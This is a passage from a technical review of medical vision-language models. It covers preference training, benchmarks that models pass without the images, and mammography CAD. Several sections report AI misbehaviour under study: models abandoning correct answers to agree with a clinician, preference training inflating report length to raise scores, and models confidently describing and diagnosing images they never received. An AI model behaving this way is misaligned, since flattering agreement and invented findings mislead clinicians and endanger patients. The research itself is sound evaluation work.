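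Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained with DPO on reference answers. The model's answers shrank to the length of the references and its preference accuracy rose, but its medical accuracy did not. They also give examples of DPO replacing a correct explanation with a wrong one-word answer. In one, HuatuoGPT-Vision was asked whether the costophrenic angles (the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs) were preserved on an X-ray. It originally said yes and explained why, but after DPO it answered "No".

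The team also tested the effect of style directly by using the same loss with three kinds of preference pairs. The table shows HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy on open-ended questions.

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 40.5% |
| Short reference against the model's own long answer | 47.8% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the short reference style | 52.4% | 44.2% |
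| Both answers in the model's own style | 55.4% | 39.5% |

When the styles differed, training barely improved accuracy on SLAKE and slightly lowered it on VQA-RAD. Matching the styles helped considerably on SLAKE. On VQA-RAD, only the short style helped, which the researchers attributed to that dataset's very short answers.

### How FIRE-MPO changes the training

FIRE-MPO starts with the model's own answer. If the answer is wrong, another language model replaces only the incorrect phrase, and the edited version becomes the preferred answer. If the answer is right, the other model inserts a plausible error, and the edited version becomes the rejected answer. The two answers have the same style, and the reward depends only on the words that differ.

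The method also trains on images damaged with noise, which normally covers only the relevant region, such as a lesion, as in MMedPO. For these images, training reverses the preference and favours the wrong answer over the correct one. The aim is to discourage correct guesses that the image doesn't support, but it would be safer to teach the model to say that the image is unreadable. The reversal is especially odd for questions about the whole image, such as whether it is an MRI scan, because the team adds only weak noise in those cases, which should leave the type of scan easy to recognise. Overall, the damaged images made little difference, raising HuatuoGPT-Vision's average from 69.3 to 69.7.

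A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence mattered much more. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and FIRE-MPO applies it in both directions. One direction penalises the model for making words unlikely when the frozen copy gives them high probability, and the other penalises it for making words likely when the frozen copy gives them low probability. Without any KL penalty, the model scored 58.4 on chest X-ray reports, compared with 71.6 before training and 80.7 with the full method.

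### What FIRE-MPO improved

FIRE-MPO had the best average among the six preference-training methods that the team compared. It beat DPO by 5.3 points on HuatuoGPT-Vision and 4.7 on Qwen3-VL-4B, but it beat the next-best methods by 1.6 and 1.3 points. Those methods, RRPO and Mask-DPO, also restrict the reward to part of the answer.

The table compares FIRE-MPO with the best of the other five methods on each test. GREEN uses a language model to score a generated report against the radiologist's report. Precision falls when the generated report adds findings that are not in the radiologist's report, and recall falls when it omits findings the radiologist reported.

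| Test | HuatuoGPT-Vision: FIRE-MPO | Best other method | Qwen3-VL-4B: FIRE-MPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, closed questions | 81.3 | 81.3 (Mask-DPO) | 81.3 | **82.4** (DPO) |
| SLAKE, open questions | **61.3** | 59.1 (MMedPO, RRPO) | **60.3** | 60.1 (RRPO) |
| VQA-RAD, closed questions | 71.3 | **73.2** (Mask-DPO) | **71.3** | 69.3 (Mask-DPO) |
| VQA-RAD, open questions | **45.3** | 43.7 (RRPO, Mask-DPO) | 41.1 | **41.6** (RRPO) |
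| Reports, GREEN | **80.7** | 78.8 (RRPO) | **76.2** | 75.1 (Mask-DPO) |
| Reports, precision | **82.5** | 77.1 (RRPO) | **89.5** | 85.1 (RRPO) |
| Reports, recall | 63.6 | **68.5** (MMedPO) | 73.9 | **76.3** (Mask-DPO) |

FIRE-MPO did not achieve the highest recall with either model, and a missed finding can be the most dangerous kind of error. The published averages match the mean of only the SLAKE, VQA-RAD and GREEN scores, so they do not appear to include recall. On all four sets of questions, other medical models of about 7 billion parameters scored higher without this training. OctoMed, for example, scored 88.5 on VQA-RAD's closed questions.

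The DPO baseline has the same question-answering scores as the experiment with pairs in the model's own style, so it seems that this baseline already used the edited pairs and that the 5.3-point gap reflects the other changes. A separate experiment on SLAKE varied the pairs and the loss independently. Short reference-style pairs with the DPO loss scored 62.0. Switching only the pairs to edited ones raised the score to 64.3, switching only the loss to FIRE-MPO raised it to 63.8, and switching both raised it to 68.1.

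All of these outcomes were scored automatically. GPT-4o-mini helped build the question-answering pairs and also judged the final answers. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and no clinician graded the severity of the errors. The comparison also leaves out SFT on the same examples, which accounted for most of the gain in Kim and colleagues' tests.

### Longer answers

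Preference training can also make answers longer. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, to write four reports for each image, then scored the reports with GREEN and paired the best with the worst. The preferred and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%. Yet with the DPO settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. Radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

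To penalise length, the team then divided the GREEN score of any report longer than the reference by the ratio of the two lengths. Choosing settings by this score brought the average report length down to 68.7 words. The model still improved on CheXbert, a separate measure that checks reports for 14 labels, mostly findings. Its average score rose from 47.9 to 51.4, and to 53.7 when the preference pairs came from a general measure of text similarity instead of GREEN. The stronger CheXagent-2 gained less, rising from 55.1 to 56.4. These results are good evidence that preference training can improve the clinical content of reports when developers control for length.

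Length can also distort comparisons between finished models. HealthBench Hard is a set of health questions that graders mark against written criteria. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a length correction that subtracts about 7.8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and scored 25.3 after the correction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 and scored 41.2. Those lengths imply uncorrected scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the correction reversed their order.

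### Agreement with the user

A model that gives way to a clinician's mistaken opinion cannot act as a check on it. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six vision-language models on 1,151 questions about medical images. Whenever a model answered correctly, they told it in separate conversations that a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or current guidelines supported a different answer. Qwen3-VL-8B scored best at avoiding invented content, but none of its correct answers survived all three kinds of pressure. IDEFICS2, the most resistant model on the VQA-RAD questions, kept 30% of its correct answers. The study compared finished models, so it does not show which stage of training caused the problem.

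Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of preference training in OLMo 3, an open general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged the model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% afterwards.

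The training pairs contained no obvious examples of giving way. But in about half of them, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way. DPO seems to have picked up this difference from many answers that each looked harmless. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, but when the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs before training, the rate of giving way fell to 0.6%.

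Other evidence suggests that most of this behaviour appears earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each training stage on three benchmarks, one of which included medical questions. Preference training increased agreement with users in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Both teams tested OLMo 3, but Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which it gave in when users disputed correct answers rose only 3.3 points after DPO, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their challenges escalated and included citations, which may have made the model give in so often before DPO that the rate had little room to rise. Both teams found that the rate fell slightly after DPO for Tülu 3, whose preferred and rejected answers came from a mixture of models. The risk therefore depends heavily on which people or models wrote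 the preference pairs.

### A warm tone

Training a model to sound warm can also lower its medical accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on them. Errors on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies in a cold style. Error rates then ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before, so the warmth itself probably caused most of the increase in errors.

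Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. It shows what could happen if the people or programs choosing between answers favoured warm ones, but it does not show that medical preference training has had this effect.

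### Would better pairs and expert labels solve the problem?

These failures may come from easily produced pairs and automated judges rather than from preference training itself. The results for edited pairs and the length-controlled reports from Hein and colleagues partly support this explanation. *TD-DPO* (2026) adds an example from dialogue about autism interventions. Focusing training on the words that differ between answers reduced agreement with users more than the other tested methods did, on all three starting models.

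Edited pairs still depend on the reference being right. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) starts from the problem that existing radiology reports systematically leave out findings that are visible on the image. If a model mentions a small fluid collection that the radiologist did not record, an editor working from the report may treat it as an error, and training would then teach the model to omit it. Omitting it would also raise an automated score based on the same report.

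Expert labels avoid this difficulty if the experts look at the case themselves, but they bring other problems. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found such problems in an analysis of 26,804 choices by clinicians between pairs of model answers. The clinicians did not know which model had written each answer. In about 5,200 of the comparisons, the same clinician had also rated both answers for accuracy and harmlessness.

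| Rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the rejected answer | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Worse | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The table only partly supports Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety. When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the safer one about 93% of the time, and when they differed in accuracy, clinicians chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time. But in roughly two-fifths of the pairs, the clinician saw no difference on a given criterion and must have chosen for some other reason. DPO would treat those pairs like any others and learn whatever distinguished the answers.

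Presentation is one likely reason. In the same study, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But the two sets of features overlap considerably, and completeness can matter clinically.

For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own questions. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After the researchers accounted for which model wrote the answer and how it was formatted, length had no significant effect on preference, but bold text and lists did. Of the 153 comments in which clinicians explained a choice, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy.

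Elhassan and colleagues corrected a ranking of models by reversing each preference where the chosen answer had the worse rating for accuracy or harmlessness. Doing the same in a training set would fix the few contradictory pairs but leave the much larger number of ties. Developers could drop the ties or collect separate ratings for each clinical error, but Elhassan and colleagues did not train a model to test whether either change would make its answers safer.

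## Medical image tests that models pass without the images

Many of the gains in the preceding sections were measured on question-answering benchmarks. They reflect better image reading only if the questions require the image. Evaluators can check this by asking the same questions without the images. The resulting score, called the text-only baseline, is high on several popular medical benchmarks.

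### Answers about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of its six benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level exam questions with images). Each model took every test once with the images and once without. The instructions were the same both times, so the models weren't told that images were missing.

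The team uses the word "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received. Its mirage score is a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

The instructions for the multiple-choice tests required the model to select an answer, which discouraged it from pointing out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues therefore also asked 200 open questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without that instruction or any images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing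 image without doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

This could matter in a hospital if an image fails to upload. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. The companies' chat products detected missing images more often than the same models did when software called them directly, which is how a hospital system would probably use them.

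*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation based on the training loss. If the question already makes the answer fairly predictable, the image can improve the prediction only slightly, so a model that ignores the image can have a loss almost as low as one that uses it. The language model is also trained extensively on text before it receives any images, which makes relying on the question easier to learn. Across the study's ten subject areas, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

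### Correcting the score for guessing

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 60% without them. Its mirage score is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. But random guessing would get 25% right, so a model that learned nothing from the text would still have a mirage score of 0.31. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies removes this effect:

corrected score = (60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 35 ÷ 55 = 0.64

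The correction is larger when questions have fewer options. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes-or-no, so chance accuracy is 50%. The same accuracies of 80% and 60% would then give a corrected score of 0.33.

Asadi and colleagues published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. The table applies the correction to the two medical benchmarks whose questions have five options, where random guessing would average 20%.

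| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
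| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved more than half of their above-chance accuracy without the images. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. On both benchmarks, the images added more to its accuracy than the text alone provided. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark. The counts behind these figures come from a later experiment in the same paper, so the two results may reflect different runs.

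Even a high corrected score does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. A radiologist who reads that a patient has a fever and a productive cough might guess pneumonia before opening the X-ray, but would still look at it. Many of these questions include case descriptions, and using them is part of good diagnosis. The mirage score measures how much of a benchmark result a model could achieve from the text alone, not how it reached each answer when it had the image.

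Accuracy without images also depends on a model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that normally used the image answered No whenever they responded to a question about a finding, so their accuracy on the questions they answered equalled the share whose correct answer was No.

The high baselines affect how to interpret progress between models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points on image-based datasets, including MedXpertQA-MM, and describes the gain as consistent with better integration of images and text. But GPT-5 also gained up to 26 points on the text-only version of MedXpertQA, so better reasoning about the written case could explain much of its gain on the version with images.

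### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *ReXVQA*, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They had GPT-4o write the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. They then compared models with three radiology residents on 200 cases. MedGemma scored 83.8% and the best resident 77.3%. They described this as a milestone in which AI exceeded expert performance.

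Asadi and colleagues tested whether a model could do this well without any X-rays. They used 100,000 of the ReXVQA training questions for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings in the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

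The questions must contain clues to the answers, although the study does not identify them. GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong options, and may have made them recognisably different. For example, over a third of the questions test whether a finding is absent. If three options in one of these questions are findings that often occur together and the fourth is unrelated, a model could learn to choose the unrelated one.

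This experiment shows that a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays, so a high score on the test is not enough to show that a model reads X-rays well. The experiment does not prove that MedGemma, which did receive the X-rays, used the same clues to score 83.8%. The text-only model had 100,000 practice questions, and a model without that practice may have had to rely on the image. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images.

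The comparison with people was also uneven, because the residents were still in training and had not practised on thousands of questions in the same style. Lotfinia and colleagues show how much the choice of cases can affect such comparisons. On 80 X-rays that all contained the finding in question, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering Yes, while three qualified radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, the two radiologists who took part scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

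### Contaminated and private benchmarks

Some of the accuracy without images may come from contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. The images and cases in VQA-RAD, for instance, come from MedPix, a free online database. Asadi and colleagues also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This may be a sign of contamination, but the name could also help a model recognise the style of question without having seen the answers.

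Asadi and colleagues recommend the usual defence, which is to keep the test questions private. This stops a model from memorising individual answers, but the model can still learn patterns from the public training set that run through all the questions. ReXVQA already has a private test set, and the researchers evaluated their text-only model on it too.

### Removing the compromised questions

Test makers often screen questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when told to guess than when they left out the image without saying so. This screening can therefore miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

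Their alternative, B-Clean, has three main steps:

1. Every model in the comparison takes the test without images and without a warning.
2. The evaluator removes each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. All the models take the remaining questions with images.

Researchers can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove any remaining questions that model can answer. The researchers did not use this optional step for the results below, which also include MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark.

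| | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but many of the removed questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Pure guessing could remove about half of a five-option benchmark even if its questions contained no clues to the answers.

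The remaining questions are also unusually hard. Every model answered them wrongly from the text alone, so a model that relies on the text when an image is unclear will tend to choose a wrong option. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaned scores probably understate how well the models read images, while the original scores may overstate it.

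Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even those comparisons are uncertain. They report that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only second and third place swapped, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The gaps between the swapped models were 1 to 2 points on about 400 to 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

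### Stable answers that don't depend on the image

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer however a question is worded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested whether such training makes a model rely less on the image. They applied two checks to each yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray. The first was whether the answer stayed the same across five rewordings. The second was whether it changed when they removed the image. Together the checks define four groups:

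| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one rewording | Fragile | Worst |

The researchers trained MedGemma to give matching probabilities to different wordings of a question. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They adapted 5 of the model's 34 layers in one version and all 34 in another. The table shows the results on 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR. The correct answer was Yes for about half of them.

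| | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | Answers that changed with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 13 | 25 | 29 | 42.9% |
| Five layers adapted | 21 | 13 | 57 | 7 | 20.4% |
| All layers adapted | 17 | 2 | 77 | 2 | 4.1% |

After all the layers were trained, rewording changed far fewer answers, but the "dangerous" group grew from 25.5% to 78.6%. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that consistency training can hide a loss of visual grounding.

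About half of that growth is less worrying. The "dangerous" and "worst" groups together contain all the answers that stayed the same without the image. The "dangerous" group grew by 52 but the "worst" group shrank by 27, so their combined total rose by 25, from 54 to 79. In effect, some answers that already stayed the same without the image also became stable under rewording, which is an improvement.

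### What a perfect reader would score

A more serious problem with the "dangerous" label is that it can apply to a model that reads every X-ray correctly. Suppose such a model answers Yes whenever it has no image. When an X-ray shows the finding, the model answers Yes with or without the image, so the case counts as "dangerous". The label would apply to about 50% of the balanced MIMIC-CXR cases and 81% of the cases in PadChest, the study's second dataset, where 81% of the answers are Yes.

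More generally, a perfect reader's answer matches its text-only answer exactly when the text-only answer is correct, so its "dangerous" share equals its text-only accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report that accuracy, but their PadChest figures are enough to calculate it. The answers are only Yes or No, so if removing the image changed a wrong answer, the text-only answer must have been right. The last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy. LLaVA-Rad is a second medical model, which they tested before and after similar training.

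| | "Dangerous", MIMIC-CXR | "Dangerous", PadChest | PadChest accuracy with images | PadChest accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader that says Yes without an image | about 50% | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| MedGemma | 25.5% | 9.1% | 42.3% | 98% |
| MedGemma, five layers adapted | 58.2% | 53.8% | 71.7% | 98% |
| MedGemma, all layers adapted | 78.6% | 60.7% | 41.5% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 65.4% | 98.5% | 82.6% | 82% |
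| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | 56.4% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 96% |

Untrained MedGemma got 98% of the PadChest questions right without the images and only 42% right with them, so the wording of the questions must reveal nearly all the answers. Judging from the example questions, a model might do this well by answering Yes to questions that name a specific finding and No to questions about "any acute abnormality".

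This also explains why only 0% to 26% of the "ideal" answers on PadChest were correct in the four configurations that had any. An "ideal" answer is one that the image changed, and on this dataset the image usually changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper proposes flagging any model with more than half of its cases in the "dangerous" group, but on PadChest this rule would flag even a perfect reader.

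Only LLaVA-Rad before training has a "dangerous" share on PadChest (98.5%) that is clearly above the perfect reader's. It gave the same answer with and without the image almost every time, and its accuracy was close to the 81% that always answering Yes would achieve. This is good evidence that the PadChest images had little influence on its answers, although they did shift its answer probabilities.

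On the balanced MIMIC-CXR questions, the fully adapted MedGemma scored 78.6%, well above 50% even allowing for the small sample. LLaVA-Rad scored 65.4% before training, which is also above 50%, but with less certainty. The other two adapted versions scored 58.2% and 56.4%, too close to 50% to distinguish from a perfect reader. All these comparisons assume that, unlike the PadChest answers, the MIMIC-CXR answers can't be inferred from the questions alone, and the paper has no accuracy breakdown that would settle this.

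Sadanandan and Behzadan also report a correlation of −0.89 between the rate of changed answers and the size of the "dangerous" group. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer that changes with rewording cannot be "dangerous". It is fairer to compare only the stable answers. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of MedGemma's stable answers that also stayed the same when the image was removed rose from 25 of 56 (45%) before training to 77 of 94 (82%) after all the layers were adapted. This supports a weaker form of the central warning, that consistency training can make answers less dependent on the image and that a low rate of changed answers would not reveal it.

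Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in an X-ray with the opposite finding, which is a better test than removing the image. They also swapped in X-rays with the same finding status, to see how often answers changed when they should not. MedGemma 1.5 changed 53.5% of its answers when the correct answer changed and 23.9% when it did not, a difference of 29.6 points. This difference would be 100 points for a perfect reader and 0 for any model that always gives the same answer to a question, whatever the mix of Yes and No cases. It was between 23 and 42 points for the four systems that used the image.

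### Reordering the options

Wording can also affect accuracy directly. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 images for each of four diagnostic tasks, half of them showing the disease. They asked about each image in several ways, including a pair of prompts that differed only in the order of the options "Pneumonia" and "No Pneumonia".

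MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia rose from 56% to 75% when the answer options listed "No Pneumonia" first. The paper's other scores show that MedGemma correctly cleared all 50 people without pneumonia in both versions. But it detected only about 6 of the 50 people with pneumonia when "Pneumonia" came first, compared with about 25 when it came second. Reversing the options raised its sensitivity from 12% to 50%, a larger difference than most of the training methods earlier in this report produced.

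LLaVA-Med's answers changed with the wording of the question. It classified every patient as free of pneumonia in both versions of the two-option question, and every patient as having pneumonia in the other four wordings. This reversal did not affect its accuracy, which was 50% on all six wordings because half the patients had pneumonia.

The general-purpose Gemma model declined to answer 84% of the time when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia, compared with 1% or 6% when it had two options to choose from. Its results on a benchmark with only one wording could therefore depend heavily on which wording the benchmark's makers chose.

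A model's answer to an identically worded question can depend on the computer system running it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran a medical language model in a standard setup and then split it across two processors. Its output differed on 25.5% of about 48,600 exam questions. The model was text-only, and the figure does not show how many differences mattered medically. The result suggests that a hospital should test a model on the system that will run it.

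### Questions that need the image

Clinicians can improve a benchmark by choosing questions that need the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 such questions from cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer, which may be better behaviour when the image is missing.

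Clinicians had judged that the text of these questions gave no clue to the answer, so Gu and colleagues looked for clues in the options. They replaced each question's four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the level of chance. The original wrong options had evidently helped it guess, perhaps because it had learned which answers tend to appear together or had seen the questions before. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

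Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this drop as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, but the result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 16.7%, the share of questions it first got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

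*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tests models with a blank image, a pixel-shuffled image, a similar-looking image from another case, and no image, to measure how much of their accuracy comes from the image rather than from textual shortcuts. *OpenMedReason* (2026) also grades the model's written reasoning. Blank images reduced the accuracy of five models by roughly 25% and their reasoning scores by 30% to 51%. Grading the reasoning therefore makes the lack of an image easier to detect, but the accuracy figures suggest that many of the questions can still be answered from the text.

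A good test should also let the model say that it cannot tell. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) offered this option on cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, while adding noise or blur to the images in stages until they were completely black. Hao and Floresca then found the stage at which the share of confidently correct answers fell to what always giving the most common answer would have scored. At that stage, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. These percentages are not error rates, because some of the answers were correct and some of the images may still have been readable.

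A model can also decline to answer whether or not the image is readable. Ovis, a general-purpose model in the same study, declined nearly every question on two of the three datasets even with undamaged images. Evaluators therefore need to count how often a model declines on undamaged images as well as on unreadable ones.

*ABRA* (2026) isolates image reading in another way. It gives AI agents that operate radiology software two versions of each task. In one, the benchmark supplies the findings and the agent only has to record them. In the other, the agent must find them in the images. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for marking abnormalities and assigning BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging.

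| | Marking, findings supplied | Marking, from images | BI-RADS, findings supplied | BI-RADS, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could operate the software almost perfectly but almost never marked an abnormality correctly from the images. The BI-RADS scores fell less, perhaps because an agent can guess among a few categories but has to locate an abnormality to mark it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

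## Mammography software: from approval on test readings to a randomized trial

Breast screening has the longest record of what happened to patients after imaging software came into routine use. Unlike LVLMs, the programs in this section look only for breast cancer on mammograms, and they mark places on the image or score it instead of writing text. The first programs reached the market with good results from test readings but did little for women in ordinary clinics. A randomized trial of more than 100,000 women tested a later generation.

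### What supported approval in 1998

In June 1998 the FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker, the first widely sold system for computer-aided detection (CAD). It scanned a mammogram film with a laser, searched the digital copy for possible signs of cancer and marked the suspicious areas. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the radiologist was meant to read the films unaided first, then turn on the markers and check the marked areas for anything overlooked.

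According to a press paper from the FDA (1998), the agency based its approval on the manufacturer's clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. Radiologists detected about 80 of every 100 cancers without the program and almost 88 with it. The agency estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, while the other half looked benign. A gain of eight would therefore mean catching most of the overlooked cancers.

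Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe the early studies in favour of CAD as laboratory work on selected mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test reading in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found after a negative screening. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free women for further tests, up from 16.9%.

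In that test, the 19 readers together made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each extra cancer. But a quarter of the test cases were cancers, compared with about 1 in 200 screening mammograms in Lehman and colleagues' data. If the same changes in accuracy applied to 2,000 screened women, 10 of them with cancer, CAD would find about one more cancer and cause roughly 140 more false recalls.

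### How CAD spread

Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The next year Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year.

Most of this growth came before anyone had good data on outcomes. The first large comparison, published in 2007, used 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after adoption, and with results from the 36 facilities that did not adopt it.

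Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Both studies used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
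|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

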